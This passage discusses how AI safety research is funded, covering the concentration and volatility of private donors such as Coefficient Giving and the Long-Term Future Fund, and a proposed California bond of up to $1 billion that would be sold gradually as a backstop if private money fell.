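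Private funding's strongest advantage is speed, and it currently provides far more money. Coefficient Giving expects more donors to enter the field. But funding is concentrated. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the giving that Manifund expects in 2026, and Moskovitz also supports two of the other funds. Private funders' plans can also change abruptly. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund says the money apparently never materialized.

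Some of this money also depends on the success of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and many potential donors hold shares in other developers. A sharp fall in AI stocks could shrink private support for safety research. It would also reduce California's tax revenue and make yearly appropriations harder to get.

A bond would be most useful if private funding for AI safety research fell. Voters could authorize the full $1 billion and tell the finance committee to sell only small amounts while private money was plentiful. If donors withdrew, the state could borrow more to keep research groups together. California would pay no interest on the unsold bonds and might never need to borrow the full amount. The committee would still have to agree to each sale, and investors would have to be willing to lend during a downturn, which was a problem for CIRM in 2008.
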